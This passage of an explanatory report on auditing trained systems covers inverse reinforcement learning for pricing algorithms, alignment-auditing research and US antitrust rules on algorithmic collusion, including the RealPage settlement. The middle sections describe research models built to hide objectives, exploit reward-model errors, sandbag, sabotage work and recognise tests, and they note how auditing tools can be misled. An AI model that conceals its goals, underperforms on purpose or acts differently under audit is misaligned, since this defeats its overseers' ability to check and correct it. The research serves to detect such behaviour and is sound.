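How much a prompt earns also depends on the prompts rivals use. When Fish and colleagues paired the profit prompt with the volume prompt, both firms still charged supracompetitive prices, but the firm with the volume prompt earned more. A company that tested each prompt against a copy of itself would prefer the profit prompt, but one that tested them against a rival using the profit prompt might prefer the volume prompt. The final text would not reveal this selection, just as a trained program does not reveal that a firm picked it for its trial profits, so an auditor should ask for the rejected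 prompts and their results.

The model's notes are harder to control. They become part of the next prompt, and the implantation trials showed that a single sentence in them can change the price. So after the first day, the model is following text that the auditor never approved. Bichler and colleagues recommend logging the model version, the prompt, the market data, the stored notes, each price recommendation and any human override. This would at least let an auditor reconstruct what the model received.

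The supplier may also replace the model while the shop's prompt stays the same. The volume prompt's different results with GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3.1 show how much a replacement could change the results. Fish and colleagues say it is still an open question what in a model's training leads it to avoid price wars, and the shop can't remove that tendency by editing its own files.

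## Examining the trained system for its objective

An auditor who can't find out what a model was rewarded for in training can still study the finished model and try to work out what it pursues. This is worth doing even when the reward is known, because the CoinRun player was rewarded for getting coins and still ran to the right-hand wall. Evidence can come from the model's choices, its answers to questions or the activity inside its network.

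### Working backwards from choices

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a policy and looks for reward functions that would make that policy the best one. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell described the full set of reward functions that fit a given policy, and this set always has many members.

Suppose a frozen kettle program charges €15 every day, whatever the rival does, and the auditor considers only rewards for the same day (γ = 0). Each cell gives the reward at €15, then at €18:

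| Possible reward | Rival charges €15 | Rival charges €18 |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's profit | 120, 40 | 200, 160 |
| Kettles sold | 24, 5 | 40, 20 |
| Minus the rival's profit | −120, −200 | −40, −160 |
| Always 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

All four rewards explain the program's behaviour, because €15 scores at least as high as €18 under each of them. Under the constant reward every price is equally good, so any behaviour counts as optimal. A competition authority would care a great deal whether the program was seeking profit or trying to ruin its rival, but it can't tell which from these choices.

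Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate the ambiguity that experiments can remove from the ambiguity they can't. No experiment can reveal a reward's scale or an added constant, but these don't affect which behaviour is best, and neither does potential-based shaping. No experiment can rule out a constant reward either. The remaining ambiguity comes from watching the system in too few environments.

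In an example from Amin and Singh, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, has a smaller reward and the agent passes through it when doing so adds no steps. An experimenter can find out by moving the walls. If the agent goes to y when y is four steps away and x is eleven, y must have some reward. Amin and Singh proved that an experimenter who can rearrange the environment at will needs few experiments, because the number grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. When they used a single maze, their best estimate of the rewards, which ranged from 0 to 10, was wrong by more than 5 for at least one square.

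For the kettle program, the auditor could raise the shop's wholesale cost to €14 and leave the rival's at €10. When the rival charges €18, the shop's profit is then 40 at €15 and 80 at €18. Switching to €18 would rule out maximising sales or harming the rival as the program's objective, and staying at €15 would rule out maximising daily profit. But this test works only if the program receives the cost as an input. A program that observes only prices would stay at €15 whatever its training had rewarded.

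In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) studied agents whose objective includes a bonus for randomness. They proved that an observer can recover the reward, up to a constant, from the agent's behaviour in sufficiently different environments or under two discount factors. An auditor can rarely use the second method, because the company would have to train the system twice.

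These methods also assume that the system pursues its objective well. The Q-learning programs that de Moraes and De Losso studied learned from a profit reward but missed more profitable plans, so a method that assumes optimal behaviour would wrongly rule out profit as their objective. Even a method that correctly identified a pricing program's objective would usually find profit, so the tests of frozen programs against new partners and forced price changes are more informative about collusion.

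### A range of candidate objectives

An auditor can keep all the candidate rewards and calculate how probable each one is, instead of picking one that fits. Suppose the four kettle objectives start out equally likely, and a program picks the price that scores higher under its objective 90% of the time, or chooses between the two prices at random if they score the same. The auditor multiplies each candidate's starting probability by the probability of the program's choice under that candidate, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

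| Objective | At the start | After ten days at €15 | After one more day at €15, with a cost of €14 and the rival at €18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 25% | 33% | 5% |
| Kettles sold | 25% | 33% | 47% |
| Harm to the rival | 25% | 33% | 47% |
| Always 0 | 25% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Ten ordinary days almost rule out the constant reward, because a coin would rarely land the same way ten times. Another hundred ordinary days would not help distinguish the other three rewards, but a single day with a different cost would help a lot.

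Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, apply this reasoning to language models. They have two copies of a model, one from before a stage of training and one from after it, continue the same prompts. Their method treats the trained copy's text, $o^+$, as better than the earlier copy's text, $o^-$, under the unknown reward R:

$$P(o^+ \text{ is preferred to } o^-) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha[R(o^+) - R(o^-)]}}$$

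The constant α sets how reliably the preferred text has the higher reward. The reward R is a weighted sum of numbers that the model uses internally to represent the text, and the auditor wants to find the weights. Each weight starts with a wide range of plausible values around zero. Bou and colleagues split the data into five rounds and used the ranges from each round as the starting point for the next.

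They tested the method on one task, training six small models of 70 million to about a billion parameters to write less toxic text. An existing toxicity classifier supplied the true reward. Before this training, the models wrote toxic continuations for about 12% to 26% of a set of high-risk prompts, and afterwards most did so for 2% or less. For the Llama model, whose rounds they report in detail, the range of plausible rewards narrowed in every round.

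Bou and colleagues then trained the original model on the average of the recovered rewards. With the reward from round one, the model learned to write fragments such as "Edit. And", which contain no toxic words but make no sense. With the rewards from later rounds, it wrote fluent text and became about as non-toxic as a model trained on the true reward. So a partly identified reward can look right on the examples it was recovered from and still be easy to hack.

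They also found that uncertainty about a text's reward had a correlation of 0.989 with how much the text differed from the training data. This is unsurprising, because in a weighted sum the uncertainty grows with distance from the data almost by construction. If the true reward isn't a weighted sum of those features, more data will narrow the range around the wrong answer. Bou and colleagues acknowledge that the linear reward is restrictive. They also tested under favorable conditions, with a single known objective and a copy of each model from just before the training, which an outside auditor may not get.

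### A game with a hidden objective

Researchers at Anthropic tried a harder version in 2025, with a language model trained to conceal its objective and four teams who had to find it. Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes how a separate group built the model:

1. They invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving a high score to any recipe that contains chocolate. They then trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on made-up documents that presented these errors as real.
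2. They trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors.
3. They trained it never to reveal why it behaved this way.

The finished model also exploited the five errors left out of the second step. The only link between the 52 behaviours was the documents' claim that reward models score them highly, so the researchers concluded that the model had learned a general objective of doing whatever reward models score highly.

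The four teams knew none of this, and they had different levels of access to the model and its training data. After an open-ended investigation, each team received one example of the model's odd behaviour and had to explain its cause and list the other behaviours with the same cause. Three teams succeeded, and the one with no access to the training data failed. On the best team, one researcher found the decisive documents in 90 minutes.

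Teams found many oddities just by talking to the model, such as chocolate in a sushi recipe, but the model said the chocolate added depth of flavour. It also rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. Some teams wrote the first words of a secret plan and had the model continue, and it sometimes wrote that it should avoid mentioning reward models. But in each successful audit, the breakthrough came when the team found the tiny part of the training data that described the 52 errors. The team could then read the list or ask the model for it.

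The 90-minute search used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into "features" that are easier to interpret. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and looked through the features it activated. One of them responded most strongly to training documents about reward-model errors. Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data by meaning, using the same sentence, worked equally well, so finding those documents did not require looking inside the model.

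Access to the weights (the network's learned parameters) was more useful for finding causes. If an auditor wants to know why the model put chocolate in an omelette, searching the data for similar text only returns more recipes, and a conversation with the model can't show the cause either. With access to the weights, an auditor can see that features about reward-model errors were active while the model wrote the recipe. Switching those features on and off showed that they caused the model to add the chocolate.

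Anthropic acknowledges that four teams are too few to rank the methods. Its researchers also warn that in a real model there may be no small set of documents that explains what went wrong. This matters because all three successful teams depended on finding such a set.

### Automated auditors

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but language-model agents can play it any number of times. According to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), a single agent with access to the training data and interpretability tools won 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on early hypotheses, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. These figures may overstate how well the agents would do on other games, because the researchers had used the same game to develop the agent.

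The rate falls sharply without the training data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents without this data won less than 3% of the time with older interpretability tools and 12% to 15% of the time with a new one. The new tool trains one copy of the model to describe an internal state in words, and another to rebuild the state from that description. A description counts as good if the rebuilt state is close to the original. Good descriptions can still be false, and some mention phrases that were never in the conversation.

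An auditor with a 12% success rate could not fix the problem just by trying more often. Twenty independent attempts would have a 92% chance of including at least one right answer, but they would also produce about 18 wrong ones, and in a real audit nobody knows the right answer in advance.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a wider set of targets. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. For each behaviour, they combined two methods of planting it with two methods of training the model not to confess, producing 56 models in total. The agent, built on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, had ten guesses per target and succeeded if any was right.

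| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from another auditing program | 30.9% |
| A tool that pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| A tool that has the model continue raw text, with a helper model writing varied openings | 58.0% |

Some tools made the agent worse. The honesty tool often led models to claim faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these. Sometimes the agent had good evidence but couldn't use it. One model wrote programs that contained the expected test answers, and a sparse autoencoder found features related to programming-contest formats, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles.

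The success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded on 51.3% of attempts with the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents describing the behaviour. It succeeded on 22.2% with the hardest group, which had learned from examples of the behaviour and had the stronger training against confessing. With these models, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

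Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a small add-on that makes a model describe its own learned behaviours. They planted known behaviours in hundreds of copies of one model, trained a single add-on to describe them all, then attached it to models it had never been trained on. With it, an agent succeeded on 59% of *AuditBench* attempts, against 53% for the next best tool in their comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their own best tool, so the add-on's true lead may be very small. A forum post, *Who does the confessing and will they confess to anything*, found that starting the answer with misleading text could make the add-on misreport almost every time.

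Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released an open copy of Anthropic's hidden-objective model. Across 100 questions, this copy described 16 of its 52 behaviours with the add-on and two without it. It never stated that it was trying to get high scores from reward models.

Human review still improves the results of automated audits. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless ones. An auditing agent ran about 2,100 test conversations, but only one saboteur was identifiable from its summary report. A human auditor who read the most suspicious conversations classified all five models correctly within two hours. The agent had flagged the incriminating conversations individually, but they did not stand out in the averages because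 even the harmless models behaved erratically. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did.

Models that underperform on purpose are harder to catch. In AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* (2025), one team trained models to do this and another tried ten ways of detecting it. Shenoy and colleagues report that none was reliable. Their own add-on led the underperforming models to describe some kind of deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of answers, compared with 15.8% for models without the behaviour.

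A model may also behave differently because it recognises the audit. In 16% of conversations used to test whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, an Anthropic tool found signs that Claude had recognised the test, although Claude never said so. The tool found such signs in less than 1% of conversations from ordinary use.

### Whether planted objectives are easier to find

All these success rates come from tests in which researchers planted the objective or behaviour to be found. Sheshadri and colleagues concede that narrow extra training changes a small, readable part of a network, so behaviours that emerge from changes spread more widely across the network may be harder to find.

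Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026) gives evidence of this from smaller models in the *AuditBench* collection, built on Alibaba's Qwen. The documents used to plant the behaviours describe a fictional AI called PRISM-4. The models mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional maker in 15.2% of 18,584 responses, often when the prompt had nothing to do with AI. One of the benchmark's creators replied that its main results came from the Llama models. But in the same discussion, another team reported that searching for this kind of leaked training text with their tool raises the detection rate on *AuditBench* to 73%. The tool achieves this rate, which is higher than any of those above, partly by exploiting a by-product of the planting.

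The usual defence of planted cases is that researchers can make them strictly harder than real ones, so a method that works on them should work on real ones too. *Three types of model organism*, a 2026 forum post, calls these worst-case models and counts *AuditBench* among them, because its models were trained not to confess and a natural case might not have had that training. But it is difficult to establish that a planted case is harder. *Lessons from building a model organism testbed* argues that test models are by design easier to catch from their behaviour than the models people worry about.

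Both sides can accept that failures on planted cases are informative. If ten methods can't find underperformance that researchers planted, an auditor shouldn't rely on them to find it in a commercial model. Success on planted cases is weaker evidence, but researchers have also had a few successes with faults that nobody planted. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and Anthropic's new tool helped researchers find the training data responsible. However, that fault was visible and far simpler than a concealed objective.

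### Whether there is an objective to find

A trained system may have no single objective, and inverse reinforcement learning won't reveal this because it returns a reward function either way. Any policy that picks one definite action in each situation is optimal under a reward of 1 for that action and 0 for every other. For one of Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs, this reward would be a list of 225 situations with a price for each, which restates the program's pricing rule.

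An inferred objective is useful if it is much shorter than such a list and predicts what the system does in new situations. The five held-out errors in Anthropic's game were a test of this kind, and the model passed. An auditor could test a pricing program the same way, by inferring an objective from the program's prices in half the test markets and using it to predict prices in the other half. If the predictions fail, the auditor should report how the program behaves without attributing a goal to it.

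There is some evidence that the idea of an objective fits stronger models better. Arcadia Alignment scored the coherence of language models' preferences and found that it generally rose with capability, though not steadily among the most capable models. Preferences can be coherent without amounting to one simple goal. Most of the models with planted behaviours were much less coherent than the models they came from, so the auditing games may have used models that had less of an objective to find.

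An auditor who finds no objective can still learn something useful. From the 16 behaviours that Shenoy and colleagues' add-on brought out, an auditor could have demanded 16 fixes but could not have predicted the other 36 behaviours.

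## Choosing a legal rule against algorithmic collusion

Suppose a competition authority finds that two kettle shops' programs have learned to keep prices at €18, and that the owners have never been in contact. In the United States, the authority would probably have no case, because it is lawful to maximise profit and to charge a high price that no one agreed on.

### Why there is no case without an agreement

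Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Harrington explains why learning programs fall outside it. Courts want evidence that "tends to exclude the possibility" that the firms acted independently, but two managers who each install a learning program without knowing that the other has one do act independently. There is also no "meeting of minds", because neither manager knows what the programs will do. Even complete copies of both programs wouldn't reveal an agreement, because the managers never made one.

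Firms that agree on prices can't escape the law by having software carry out the agreement. Gal (2023), in *Limiting Algorithmic Coordination*, cites *United States v. Topkins*, a 2015 criminal case in which an online poster seller used pricing software to do this. But the law permits *tacit collusion*, in which each firm sets its own price but takes into account how its rivals will probably react. Gal points out that courts tolerated this partly because they assumed few markets had the right conditions for it. Pricing algorithms may make it much more common.

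Judges also had a practical reason not to outlaw tacit collusion. In 1988 Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, asked how a court could order a firm to set its prices without regard to its competitors' likely reactions. Richard Posner had argued as an academic in 1969 that the law could cover tacit collusion. But as a judge in 2015, in a case about the price of text messages, he wrote that if tacit collusion were illegal, sellers wouldn't know what price they could lawfully charge. Courts might end up regulating prices as if every seller were a public utility.

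Breyer's objection is weaker when software sets prices. A court can't order a manager to forget a rival's price, but it can order a company to remove that price from its program's inputs. However, competing firms also respond to each other's prices. In Calvano and colleagues' two-firm market, a firm that considers only today's profit earns the most by charging about 1.60 if its rival charges 1.775, and about 1.53 if the rival cuts its price to 1.60. A program without data on the rival's price would have no basis for lowering its own price in response to the cut, and its customers would pay more.

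The Federal Trade Commission can separately prohibit "unfair methods of competition", even without an agreement between firms. It tried to prohibit practices that made it easier for producers of petrol additives to match each other's prices, but an appeals court overturned its order in 1984. A rule against independently learned high prices would therefore probably need new legislation, which could apply to a program's reward, the pricing rule it learns, or its data and features.

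### Requiring short-sighted programs

The simplest limit on the reward would be a discount factor of zero. The program would then count only current profit, so the threat of a later price war would give it no incentive to keep prices high.

The experiments only partly support this rule. Lowering the discount factor removed most of the excess profit in Calvano and colleagues' market, but some of Asker and colleagues' programs still charged several times the competitive price even though they gave no weight to future profits.

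The rule would also be easy to evade, because a company could choose how long "today" lasts. Suppose the kettle company has its program choose a price once a month and scores it on that month's profit, with a discount factor of zero. The rival charges €18 until the company undercuts it, and €15 from the next day on. Over 30 days, undercutting earns €200 + 29 × €120 = €3,680, and staying at €18 earns 30 × €160 = €4,800. The scoring therefore rewards the program for avoiding a price war, although its discount factor complies with the law. A legislature would also have to fix the length of a time step, and the right length depends on how fast rivals in that market can react.

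Many firms have good reasons to look ahead that have nothing to do with collusion. Suppose the shop has 20 kettles left and no delivery until the day after tomorrow. At €15 it would sell all 20 today, for a profit of €100. At €18 it would sell 5 today, for a profit of €40, and could sell the other 15 tomorrow at €20 to visitors at a local fair, for another €150. A program with a discount factor of zero ignores tomorrow's profit, so it sells everything today. Short-sightedness can also raise prices, since a patient shop may charge less today to win customers who will come back.

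### Penalising prices above a benchmark

A regulator could instead leave the discount factor alone and require a penalty in the reward:

reward = profit − k × (price − benchmark), whenever the price is above the benchmark

The natural benchmark is the competitive price, which is 1.473 in the two-firm market, where each unit costs 1. If k is at least 0.42, the two firms can't gain by raising their prices together from 1.473, because the penalty is at least as large as the extra profit.

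This works only if the regulator knows what the product costs. In this market, the competitive price p satisfies

$$p = c + \frac{0.25}{1-q}$$

where c is the unit cost, q is each firm's share of customers and 0.25 measures how different the two products are. If the true cost is 1.1, the solution is about 1.563, with each firm selling to 46% of customers. A regulator who assumes a cost of 1.0 would still set the benchmark at 1.473, so the penalty would fall on firms that are competing honestly. On the collusion index, calculated with the wrong cost, they would score about 0.2.

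| True cost | Assumed cost | Benchmark | True competitive price | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.473 | 1.473 | The penalty falls only on supracompetitive prices |
| 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.473 | 1.563 | The penalty falls on honest pricing |
| 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.563 | 1.473 | Firms can charge 0.09 too much without a penalty |

With k = 0.42, the honest firms in the second row would do best to cut their prices to 1.473. Each firm's profit would fall by about 17%, from 0.213 to 0.176. Customers would gain at first, but a firm that needs the lost profit to pay its rent might close. If the true cost rose above 1.473, the penalty would encourage firms to sell at a loss. In the third row, both firms could charge 1.563 and earn about 16% more than the competitive profit.

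Companies know their costs better than regulators do, and they would all benefit from overstating them. An error about demand can be as harmful. If the cost is 1.0 but the number that measures product differences is 0.30 rather than 0.25, the competitive price is about 1.546. The regulator would need good estimates of both numbers for every product and would have to revise them whenever wholesale prices changed. Posner's warning about utility regulation applies here almost word for word.

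A benchmark penalty in the reward is also harder to enforce than an ordinary price control, because the company doesn't pay it. The penalty lowers the program's score in training, but the company's profit depends on the prices the program charges. A company could earn more by secretly removing the penalty, so the regulator would have the difficult task of confirming which reward the company had used. If the regulator instead charged the company money for prices above the benchmark, an ordinary profit reward would include the charge automatically, and nobody would need to regulate the reward.

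### Harrington's ban on certain pricing rules

Harrington would apply the law to what the program has learned. On his account, collusion is the reward–punishment scheme with which one firm causes its rivals to charge supracompetitive prices, and the prices are only its result.

His example is a strategy called "punish T times". In the kettle market, a shop using it would charge €18 until someone undercuts, then charge €15 for T days, then return to €18. A rival that undercuts gains 40 on the first day and loses 40 on each day of punishment. With a discount factor of 0.9, one day of punishment costs the rival 36, which is too little to deter it, but two days cost 36 + 32.4 = 68.4, which is enough. The shop never needs to contact its rival, because the rival can learn the rule by undercutting and seeing what happens.

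Harrington proposes a *per se* prohibition on certain pricing algorithms that support supracompetitive prices. Under a per se rule, a prosecutor doesn't have to show that the conduct did harm in the particular case. An investigator could prove a violation by finding the prohibited rule in the code or, since learned rules are rarely readable, by feeding the program data and observing the prices it sets. To test for "punish T times", the investigator would enter several weeks of prices at €18 followed by one undercut, and see whether the program charges €15 for a few days and then returns to €18.

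Harrington calls the practicality of this approach an open question and outlines research to answer it.

The hardest part of that research is deciding what to ban. A law can't prohibit every program that cuts its price after a rival does, because an honest competitor does that too. It could prohibit price cuts deeper than today's profit would justify. If a rival makes a small cut, from 1.775 to 1.72, a firm that considers only today's profit does best by charging about 1.58. If the rival cuts to 1.60, the firm's best price is about 1.53. Calvano and colleagues' programs charged about 1.54 after both small and large cuts, so they cut slightly too deeply after the small cuts but not after the large ones.

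Those programs look much more suspicious if an investigator considers the whole pattern. Before the cut they charged about 1.78, when 1.60 would have earned more that day, and after a few periods they went back up. A workable ban would have to describe this pattern, in which a firm charges more than would maximise that day's profit, lowers its price after a rival's cut, and later raises it again. To recognise that the initial price was too high, the investigator needs estimates of cost and demand, as the regulator did for the benchmark penalty. But the estimates can be rougher, because the gap between 1.78 and 1.60 is large, and because an error affects a test result that the company can challenge rather than every price it charges.

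### If the programs have no punishment rule

Harrington's definition fits poorly with some programs economists have studied since. De Moraes and De Losso found that programs trained in Calvano and colleagues' market responded to a price rise much as they did to a price cut, and that a patient rival could exploit most of them. Asker and colleagues' programs had no memory, so they couldn't punish a rival.

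An investigator could test one of the memoryless programs after it has stopped learning by entering different price histories. In a market where competition would bring the price to about 2, the program would charge 8.89 whether the history showed high rival prices, a price cut or a price war, because its entire pricing rule is that one number. This rule doesn't cause the rival to do anything, so it isn't collusive by Harrington's definition, and a ban on reward–punishment schemes wouldn't cover it.

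A legislature could respond in three ways. I think none is fully satisfactory, though that depends on how common colluding programs turn out to be.

A regulator could accept that the programs are lawful, even though customers pay 8.89. The price is high because neither company's software has learned that undercutting the other would be profitable, and missing a chance to earn money isn't normally an offence.

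The ban could be extended to any program that charges far more than the competitive price, whatever rule it follows. That would catch the memoryless programs, but it would again require a competitive-price benchmark, with all the problems that arise when the regulator misjudges the cost.

A law could instead regulate how programs learn. It could require them to calculate what every other price would have earned that day, which led Asker and colleagues' programs to competitive prices when they considered only current profits. An auditor could look for this calculation in the training code. But it wasn't enough for programs that also counted future profits, so it would be premature to require it by law.

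Harrington's ban would still be useful against programs that punish undercutting. It targets conduct with no obvious benefit to customers, and the authority can enforce it without deciding what everyone may charge. But it would probably catch only some of the software that keeps prices high.

### Testing programs before use

An authority could also test programs before companies install them, and refuse to approve those that fail. Calvano, Calzolari, Harrington and colleagues described similar ideas in *Science* in 2020. With testing in advance, customers wouldn't have to pay high prices for years while a case went through the courts.

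Gal objects that testing makes coordination easier to detect but does not make it illegal. If tacit collusion is lawful, a company whose program fails the test has broken no law, so the test needs to be accompanied by a law against tacit collusion. Gal accepts that rules about how companies may design their algorithms would address the cause of the problem, but warns that they could hold back the technology.

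The authority would also have to choose which markets to test in. A pricing program's behaviour depends on the number of sellers, costs, demand and its rivals' software. Testing every combination of four different numbers of sellers, four levels of cost, five levels of demand and five kinds of rival software would require 400 simulated markets. A program might pass in 399 of them but fail in the one where most of its buyers operate.

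Even a good test would reject many harmless programs. Suppose 50 out of every 1,000 programs would collude, and a test rejects 90% of those and 10% of the harmless ones. It would correctly reject 45 programs and wrongly reject 95, so about two-thirds of the rejected programs would be harmless. A second round of testing could reduce the errors, but its cost would burden a small shop more than a large chain. Many programs might need testing. Gal cites a European Commission inquiry which found that among firms that tracked competitors' prices daily, 67% used software to track them, and 35% of those also used software to change their prices automatically.

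Approval is less useful if the program keeps learning, because its pricing rule may be different six months later. Requiring companies to freeze approved programs would solve this, but a frozen program can't adapt when demand changes.

If an installed program turns out to collude, the court can order the company to remove it. But the company will probably train a replacement on the same profit reward, and the replacement may learn to collude too. An order that the replacement must pass the authority's tests would be more useful than an order to "compete". Compensating customers is harder, because someone has to calculate what they would have paid in a competitive market.

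Gal suggests four partial remedies that avoid some of these problems:

- software that shops around on behalf of consumers and gives them more bargaining power;
- stricter review of mergers that would make algorithmic coordination more likely;
- a disruptive algorithm that adds noise to the market, so that sellers find it harder to coordinate;
- a temporary freeze on one competitor's price.

Gal calls the disruptive algorithm and the price freeze more radical and doesn't necessarily recommend them. In the kettle example, if an authority freezes one shop's price at €18 for a month, the other shop can charge €15 and earn €200 a day instead of €160, with no risk of retaliation until the month is over. The authority doesn't need to know either shop's costs. But the freeze depends on the other shop's program finding the more profitable price, and a program that has stopped experimenting may never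 try €15.

### The RealPage judgment

The most detailed American rules for pricing software so far come from a case about an alleged agreement. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US government and several states sued it in August 2024 and added six property managers as defendants in January 2025. According to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explains the settlement, landlords gave RealPage confidential lease data, and the software used it to recommend rents to their competitors. The government argued that these arrangements were unlawful agreements to share information and align prices. It didn't have to show that any program had learned to collude by itself.

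The government and RealPage agreed on settlement terms in November 2025. The government received eight public comments on the terms and kept its position, according to its *Response of Plaintiff United States to Public Comments* (Federal Register, 2026). The American Antitrust Institute (2026) had sent it a critical examination of the settlement. A federal judge in North Carolina then approved the settlement, as Dixon (2026) reported on 19 May in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing. The settlement covers only the federal government's claims, and North Carolina's attorney general confirmed to WSOC-TV, a local broadcaster, that the state's own case was continuing.

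The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) distinguishes *model training*, in which RealPage fits its models to data, from *runtime operation*, in which the software uses those models to recommend a rent.

| Subject | Main rule |
|---|---|
| Rivals' data at runtime | No nonpublic data from properties with other owners |
| Rivals' data in training | At least 12 months old, and not from leases still in effect |
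| Location | Existing models may distinguish states but nothing smaller; any new model that uses rivals' data may not distinguish places within the country |
| Daily limits on price changes | The same percentage up and down, set by the landlord |
| Target number of leases | The software may not reduce it, except for rounding |
| Landlords' freedom | No penalty for rejecting a recommended rent and no incentive to accept one |

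#### The limits on data

The runtime ban has two exceptions. If a property has less than two years of its own records and its owner has no comparable property, RealPage may use data from another owner's property in a different metropolitan area. RealPage may also keep using some survey data from before 30 September 2024.

The age limit on training data mostly leaves leases that have ended, because the most common lease length is twelve months. RealPage may use rivals' rents, even old ones, to train only one of its three main models, the one that predicts whether a tenant will renew after receiving an offer. It may not use them to calculate a market rent.

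The Department of Justice permitted statewide distinctions partly because states tend to be larger than the local markets in its complaint. But the Providence metropolitan area includes all of Rhode Island and part of Massachusetts, so a model that identifies Rhode Island identifies an area smaller than a local market.

None of these limits would have prevented the high prices in Calvano and colleagues' experiment, where each program used its own profits and the prices that both firms had charged. The limits address the confidential information that landlords are accused of pooling. The judgment still lets RealPage's software use public data, including asking rents, and a rival's advertised price is public.

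#### The limits on features

The rule on target leases comes closest to regulating what the software optimises. Suppose a landlord wants to fill ten flats. All ten would rent at $2,000 a month, bringing in $20,000, but only nine would rent at $2,300, bringing in $20,700. If the software has to fill all ten, it recommends $2,000, but if it lowers the target to nine, it can recommend $2,300 and leave one flat empty. The target constrains the software's search for revenue, so changing it can change the best rent even if the revenue formula stays the same. The judgment stops RealPage's software from lowering the target, but it doesn't appear to stop a landlord from choosing a low one.

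The rule on daily price changes constrains the result of the calculation. Suppose the software can raise a rent by up to 5% a day but lower it by only 2%, and its model's output alternates daily between a large rise and a large fall. Every two days the rent is multiplied by 1.05 × 0.98 = 1.029. After 20 days it is 33% higher, despite equal numbers of rises and falls. With a limit of 5% in both directions, it would be about 2.5% lower.

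A similar rule covers the range of competitors' rents. The government alleged that the software treated the bottom of this range as a "hard floor" and the top as a "soft ceiling". If competitors' rents run from $1,800 to $2,400 and the software may go 5% above the top, to $2,520, it must now let the landlord go 5% below the bottom, to $1,710.

The judgment does not change the goal of earning revenue, so RealPage's software can still look for the most profitable rent for each landlord, within the judgment's limits and with less information about competitors. This is probably sensible, because the features named in the complaint pushed rents up in ways an inspector can check one at a time. A rule about the objective would have required defining which goals a landlord may pursue.

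#### What the monitor may inspect

The judgment provides for a monitor, whom the government selects and RealPage pays. The monitor serves for three years, and the government can extend that term by up to 18 months. The judgment lasts for seven years unless the government ends it early. The monitor may interview employees and obtain RealPage's code, pseudocode, and documents that show how the company trains its models and how its software determines rents. The judgment defines pseudocode as "any plain or natural language description of the steps taken by an algorithm".

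Pseudocode would be very helpful for checking the rules on features, because it should show any line that lowers the target number of leases or applies different limits to rises and falls. Pseudocode would reveal much less about a trained model. The judgment's definition of training mentions *random forests*, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, and pseudocode would show only that the software runs the trees and averages the results. The monitor would need the training documents to check what data the trees were trained on.

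These models also lack the kind of reward function that a pricing program learns from. RealPage trains them to make accurate predictions, such as whether a tenant will renew. The software optimises for revenue afterwards, when it uses the predictions to set a rent. An auditor who asked only what the models were trained to maximise would correctly be told prediction accuracy, but would learn almost nothing about how the software sets rents.

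The monitor could probably use Harrington's second method, entering invented data and watching the prices. Its listed powers don't specifically include such tests, but it may obtain the code and take whatever steps it and the government consider necessary. Outsiders are unlikely to see the results, because the monitor's reports are confidential except in legal proceedings or where the law requires disclosure.

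#### The landlords

The government has also settled with landlords, in some respects on stricter terms. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina's *Final Judgment* (2026) bars Greystar, one of the country's largest landlords, from using software trained on other owners' nonpublic data of any age. But it exempts software that complies with the RealPage judgment, which allows data more than 12 months old.

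Willow Bridge manages more than 240,000 homes and has its own pricing software. Terms proposed in July 2026 would bar the company from using outside landlords' nonpublic data to train or run that software, according to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026). They would also bar it from pooling its own clients' pricing data, since the owners of two buildings can be competitors even if the same company manages both. The government would be allowed to inspect the software's code and pseudocode.

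Renters brought separate lawsuits against RealPage and about 50 large owners and operators. A federal court in Tennessee has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, according to Strupp's *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (2026).

### State laws

New York and California passed laws on pricing algorithms in October 2025. New York's law, which covers only rental housing, prohibits landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the advice of software that performs a "coordinating function". Software performs this function if it collects information such as rents or lease dates from two or more landlords, processes it, and recommends rents, renewal terms or occupancy levels. Using the information to train an algorithm counts as processing it.

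The New York law has no exemption for data more than a year old, so software that complies with the RealPage judgment could still violate the law. RealPage sued to block the law in November 2025, arguing that it restricts free speech. Any law that prohibits software from giving certain advice may face the same challenge.

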